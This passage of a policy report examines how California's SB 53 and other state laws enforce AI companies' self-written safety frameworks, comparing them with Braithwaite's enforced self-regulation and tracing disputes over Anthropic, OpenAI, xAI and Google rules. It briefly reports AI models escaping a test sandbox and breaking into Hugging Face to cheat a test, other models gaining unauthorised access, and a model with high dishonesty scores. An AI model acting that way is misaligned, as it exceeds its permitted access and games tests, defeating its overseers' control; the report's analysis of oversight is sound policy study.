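None of the state laws requires an internal compliance group that is independent of the managers it checks. Nuclear regulation requires safety committees, reporting structures and quality assurance programmes, according to Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026). SB 53 requires a developer to describe the internal governance practices that will ensure it carries out its framework, but lets the company design them.

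Anthropic's nearest equivalent to Braithwaite's compliance director is the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2025 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, this officer approved decisions to train or release models, received anonymous reports of non-compliance, and had to tell the board about any breach that posed a material risk of catastrophe. In October 2024 the company appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to the post. Colleagues would find it hard to ignore someone so senior, but he also helped to lead the work that the policy was meant to restrain, so he was not independent in Braithwaite's sense.

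OpenAI divided the role in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The company's leadership appointed a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which reviewed the evidence on each model and made recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designated, made the final decision, and the board could reverse it. Braithwaite's model also let chief executives overrule their inspectors, but it required that the government be told. Neither company's policy required anyone to tell a regulator when management rejected the safety staff's advice.

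These roles become legally binding in California only if a company includes them in the framework it publishes under SB 53. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with that law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company's best-known rules may therefore differ from the ones the state can enforce.

### Whistleblowers instead of override reports

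California relies on employees to tell the state about problems that managers would rather hide. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. They may report to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the Act. A company breaches the Act if it fails to follow its own framework, so employees can report that failure without showing that anyone is in danger.

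The protection is fairly strong. If an employee proves that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports and responses with their officers and directors every quarter. Illinois has similar rules, but its Act does not shift the burden of proof in this way. RAISE has no whistleblower provisions, as Gluck noted.

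Protecting employees who come forward is in one respect better than relying on an override report, because management cannot keep information from the state just by appointing a timid compliance director. Any protected employee can come forward, but none is required to. At Upper Big Branch, frightened miners did not report conditions underground to the government's hotline. An AI researcher may risk a career and valuable shares by speaking up, even if the company obeys the law on retaliation.

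A regulator can also learn more from silence under compulsory reporting than under whistleblower protection. Braithwaite's compliance director would risk prosecution by failing to report that management had overruled them, so a year without such reports would be some evidence that management was following the director's advice. If no whistleblower comes forward, the company may be complying fully or its staff may be afraid to speak. Whistleblower protection is therefore a useful addition to compulsory reporting but a poor replacement for it.

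Incident reports don't fill the gap. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or the loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company must also report when a model deceives it to get around the company's controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk, but many other near misses would go unreported. An override report would cover a violation before anyone was hurt.

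### Why the pattern may suit AI

The strongest reason for letting AI companies write their own rules is that the companies know more than regulators do. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for officials to prescribe safe designs. They prefer management-based regulation, which they compare to a leash that lets a dog explore but needs someone to hold the other end.

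Their evidence comes from other industries, including Bennear's study of toxic pollution and research that found fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to write safety plans. They also suggest that outside review of Uber's plans might have led to more night-time testing before one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. This is speculation, but it shows how a reviewer might improve a plan without designing the car.

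Part of their argument fits frontier safety laws less well. It covers everything from film recommendations to cancer screening, whereas SB 53 deals with only a few kinds of catastrophe. A legislature could set some common requirements for preventing these, such as protecting model weights from theft. The case for company-written rules is stronger for tests and safeguards, because the companies are still inventing them.

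*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, makes a similar case for California's approach. It argues that acting too early may lock in ineffective rules, while waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules.

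AI also avoids two of the practical problems Braithwaite worried about. An agency would have to read a handful of frameworks rather than the thousands of rulebooks his critics imagined. He thought small firms could not support an independent compliance group, but a developer with revenue above $500 million can afford one.

These arguments for company-written rules depend on someone checking that companies follow them. Singer and colleagues say SB 53 empowers the government to verify companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, leaving the state to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Act's text supports this objection, since officials receive summaries and incident reports but have no power under the Act to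 inspect a company or test its models.

Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, companies may merely "go through the motions", so some form of audit is necessary. They suggest that a regulator might even have to approve a company's plan if its AI tool has a poor record. Requiring approval would add ratification for the riskiest cases, which none of the three states has done.

### Where AI differs from mines and medicines

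Braithwaite could base a minimum standard for coal mines on injury rates because mines injured people often. There is no such rate for catastrophes caused by AI. A company with weak safeguards and one with strong safeguards may both report zero catastrophes for years, and the difference would appear only after a disaster.

Regulators could look at warning signs instead, as mine inspectors look for coal dust. For AI, these might include dangerous capabilities, failed safeguards and attempts by models to evade monitoring. But inspectors can compare dust levels between mines because they measure them the same way, whereas each AI company can choose its own tests and thresholds. One company's "low risk" may therefore not mean the same as another's.

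Some of the harms may also be impossible to undo. Nobody can reliably recall a stolen model's weights once people have copied them, in the way that a drug company can recall a contaminated batch. Punishing a company afterwards is weak protection against such harm. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage that the law uses to define a catastrophe, although victims could still sue under other laws.

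Checking safeguards before release matters more when the harms are irreversible. California's SB 53 lets a company publish its risk summary on the day it releases a model, which leaves outsiders no time to object. Checks at release also don't address the risks of using the model inside the company beforehand. California asks for summaries of those risks, but a quarterly summary may arrive after the company has been using the model for months.

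The states have given this work to agencies that mainly do other things. California and Illinois chose their emergency-management offices, and New York chose its financial regulator. New York and Illinois will charge developers for administrative costs, which should help. But even the mine-safety agency, which had its own specialists, missed serious flaws in the plans at Upper Big Branch. Judging an AI company's claim that its safeguards will hold is probably harder, because there are fewer established methods to compare the safeguards with.

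Singer and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and get enough information about serious incidents. The state and AI companies compete for the same people. For example, one contributor to their report has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.

Competition between the companies is a further difficulty. Mines and drug makers compete too, but an AI company that delays a model for more testing may fear losing its place at the frontier. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models partly because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors pressed ahead. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported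 in September that Google DeepMind and Anthropic wanted industry-led standards, developed alongside government oversight, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Laws that only enforce each company's own promises may make this pressure worse. A company with a looser framework risks fewer penalties, because it has fewer promises to break, and can release its models sooner than a rival that promises more. Under Braithwaite's model, the agency could refuse to ratify the looser framework, but none of the three states has given anyone that power.

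## Have AI companies' self-written rules held up, and what repairs are proposed?

AI companies mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept their safety rules, so evidence of broken rules comes largely from outsiders who read what the companies publish. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to these rules, argues in Model Republic that safety commitments tend not to hold when they conflict with releasing a model. Its cases show how a company can escape a promise without openly breaking it, but because a watchdog looks for failures, we can't use them to estimate how often companies keep their promises.

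### Choosing which rules are binding

California can punish a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, but the company decides what to put in it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply. The state can enforce Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic also has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which it said would continue to reflect its view of best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

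The compliance framework and the voluntary policy cover overlapping but different risks, according to a July 2026 summary by Anthropic (2026). The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The voluntary policy sets thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research.

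The more important difference is in what Anthropic promises to do about these risks. Model Republic describes the compliance framework as much thinner, because it sorts risks into tiers without binding safeguards. The voluntary policy makes more specific promises, such as maintaining filters that block help with biological weapons and publishing a risk report every three to six months. California cannot penalise Anthropic under SB 53 merely for breaking these promises unless the compliance framework repeats them.

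Anthropic says the two documents have different purposes. The voluntary policy focuses on the most severe dangers, such as threats to human existence, and does not use any law's definition of catastrophe. There is also a sensible reason to keep ambitious goals out of a binding document, since a company that could be fined for missing them might stop setting them. But this leaves the state enforcing the document with the weaker rules. In Braithwaite's model, an agency could have asked Anthropic why it had not submitted its stricter rules, and could have refused to ratify the weaker ones.

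### Weakening the rules

Under the original Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic would either put specified safeguards in place or stop development and deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect that February, dropped that commitment.

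The new version also weakened Anthropic's security plans. The company kept its existing protections but moved a stronger standard, meant to stop governments from stealing a model's weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It said it could not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

Anthropic also changed its rule for models that can do AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could fully replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 set a much higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and dropped the requirement for a written explanation.

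This change removed a rule that was close to taking effect. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Outsiders can see how close the rule was to taking effect only because Anthropic was open about its doubts.

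Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rewrite. The first was that if it paused while less careful companies kept going, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The second was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to recognise danger. Model Republic reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

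The old commitment was also less firm than it sounded. Karnofsky pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise it. Since 2024, a footnote had let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection.

In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. In its new Risk Reports, it must assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. A separate public roadmap sets nonbinding safety goals. Anthropic also promised to try to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

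Four revisions followed in less than five months. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic promises to delay development only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and it cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This promise is narrower than the old commitment, which has not been restored. An outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers a model this capable and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, can also request a review. The company says no well-established organisations do this work.

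In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund gave the rewrite a mixed review. Their first reaction was negative, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the extra disclosure, and noted that Anthropic would still mostly judge itself.

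On reflection they became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought the company had three options. It could keep its promise and fall behind. It could formally keep the promise but use the footnote to avoid following it, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the danger was small. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and disclose more. They preferred the last option because they thought it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow.

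This is a good argument about what Anthropic should do on its own. It also supports regulation, because a government could impose the same safeguards on Anthropic's competitors and remove much of the reason for dropping them. Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion in its own policy, where it writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. That arrangement would be close to ratification. Williams and Freund thought that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be pressing harder for such rules.

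### Interpreting the rules

A company can leave its rules unchanged and still decide that they do not apply. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to Model Republic, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for any model with this rating. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on a later page that these safeguards might not appear to meet the required standard.

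OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Even if OpenAI did intend this, its defence is weak, because a company that cannot test for a capability has little basis for assuming that a model lacks it. An agency could have settled the meaning before the release.

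The case of xAI, which makes the Grok models, is less open to argument about wording. In August 2025 it published a framework that, as Model Republic describes it, ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Model Republic objected that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding models often do.

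A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. xAI may have improved the model to meet its limit, which would be a small success for the framework. But a limit that allows a model to lie almost half the time is a very low standard, and an agency might have sent such a rule back.

Google's dispute was about when to repeat its safety tests. In its framework, Google promised new evaluations after a material increase in a model's performance. In February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that the earlier model's evaluations still applied, and later that it had run additional ones and found the update safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Model Republic inferred that Deep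 Think had already been running on this new model, which is plausible but not proven.

Sometimes outsiders cannot see the standard. The Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons-related capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, but shared it only with selected organisations.

Model Republic reported no fine or lawsuit from a regulator over any of these disputes, and concluded in spring 2026 that "no one is making them" follow their rules. California could not have acted on xAI's 2025 release, because SB 53 was not yet in force. It could have considered the OpenAI and Google cases only if the disputed promises were in the frameworks the companies had published under SB 53.

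### Why SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a secure testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on a test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). California said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

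The Act's definitions suggest why. A company has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The models had broken into another company's systems, which is a different kind of harm. A separate duty to report a model's deception excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it and deception that does not materially increase catastrophic risk.

This gap was partly the legislature's choice. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Act separately requires OpenAI to follow its own framework, so the reporting threshold does not settle whether the company did so.

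Mission Local, which published Pho's article, reported that SB 53 also failed to cover later disclosures that models at Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom replied that the state had designed the law to be updated as threats changed. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thought Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, which would have required outside auditors.

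OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements. An expert quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez suspected that the changes could also help OpenAI by hindering competitors. OpenAI may have had both safety and competition in mind, and the changes could be worthwhile even if they favour it.

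OpenAI also showed that a company will sometimes restrain itself even when that sets back its work. In August it said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work until it had stronger security. The company said this came at great cost and delayed its research. The pause is better evidence for self-regulation than a written promise, although it came only a month after a very public failure.

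### What the proposed repairs would add

| Proposal | What it would add to current law | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Minimum standards, compulsory outside testing and emergency powers | Need legislation |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Certified reviewers and registered auditors | Signed in September 2026 |
| OpenAI's request | Compulsory monitoring during development | Company proposal |
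| An independent standards board | Minimum standards written by experts | No such body for AI |
| Licensed private regulators | Technical rules and private oversight | No such system for AI |

California's recommendations, published in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), go furthest. The state, instead of the companies, would set baseline standards, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting a model down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI models to design their own successors.

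These changes would address Americans for Responsible Innovation's complaints about SB 53's weak standards and lack of systematic checks. They would also move away from company-written rules, at least for the baseline. Braithwaite accepted national standards where local deals were too dangerous, so this shift is compatible with his model if companies still write the more detailed rules above the baseline. The recommendations do not settle how strict the baseline should be, which is the hardest part.

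Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. Congress could still block the state. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. Anthropic argued in its proposal for federal law that Congress should not override the states unless it enacts a rigorous regime for catastrophic risks.

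Two laws that Newsom signed in September may supply some of the people to do the checking. SB 813 sets up certification for independent verification organisations, which can assess models for safety risks. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) adds that these organisations can recommend ways to address the risks they find. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The November recommendations would go further and require companies to submit to independent checks.

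Outside checks can do little if the rules are weak. Model Republic points out that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework is easy to follow. It prefers the approach used in financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator supervises it. It says that nobody thinks a company should write the accounting rules it is audited against. Braithwaite did suggest in 1982 that companies write such rules, but he also wanted an agency that could reject them.

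Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a market for regulation. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license competing private regulators to work out the technical methods for achieving them. These regulators could bring in experts whom governments struggle to hire, and could update their methods faster than a legislature could. But companies might choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw regulators' licences. It would also need a way to tell whether a regulator was reducing the risk of catastrophes that have not yet happened. Hadfield was one of four experts who advised California on its recommendations.

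The main proposals don't include the override report, though adding it would take fairly little work. Anthropic's policy already says the company will promptly notify its board of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and a law could require it to send the same notice to the state.

### The case for flexible rules and disclosure

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has said that SB 53 is arguably stronger because it does not prescribe technical standards. In Model Republic's summary of his view, AI is changing too fast for policymakers to know which standards are best, so technologists should take the lead. On this view, a mistaken standard could be worse than none, because companies would put their effort into complying with it and the legislature might take years to correct it.

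Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. The company has repeatedly revised its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In 2024 it admitted that one of its tests had not been designed to provide the safety margin its policy required, because nobody could predict such margins with confidence. If a legislature had written the early thresholds into law, companies might now be following rules that Anthropic itself considered out of date.

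Disclosure has also done much of what its supporters hoped. Critics could challenge xAI and OpenAI because the companies had published their rules, and could trace Anthropic's changes through its public log. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out that California still has to decide how detailed a framework must be, so officials may be able to demand more precise promises without a new statute.

But publicity did not stop the releases that critics objected to. Most of the disputes were about whether a limit applied to a coding model or whether a company had to repeat its tests, which are simpler questions than which technical standard is best. A legislature could let technologists set the tests and thresholds and still require an outsider to decide these simpler questions before a release. That would preserve much of the flexibility Ball wants, but the outsider would have to keep up with the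 companies and would need expertise that governments and auditors are still trying to build.
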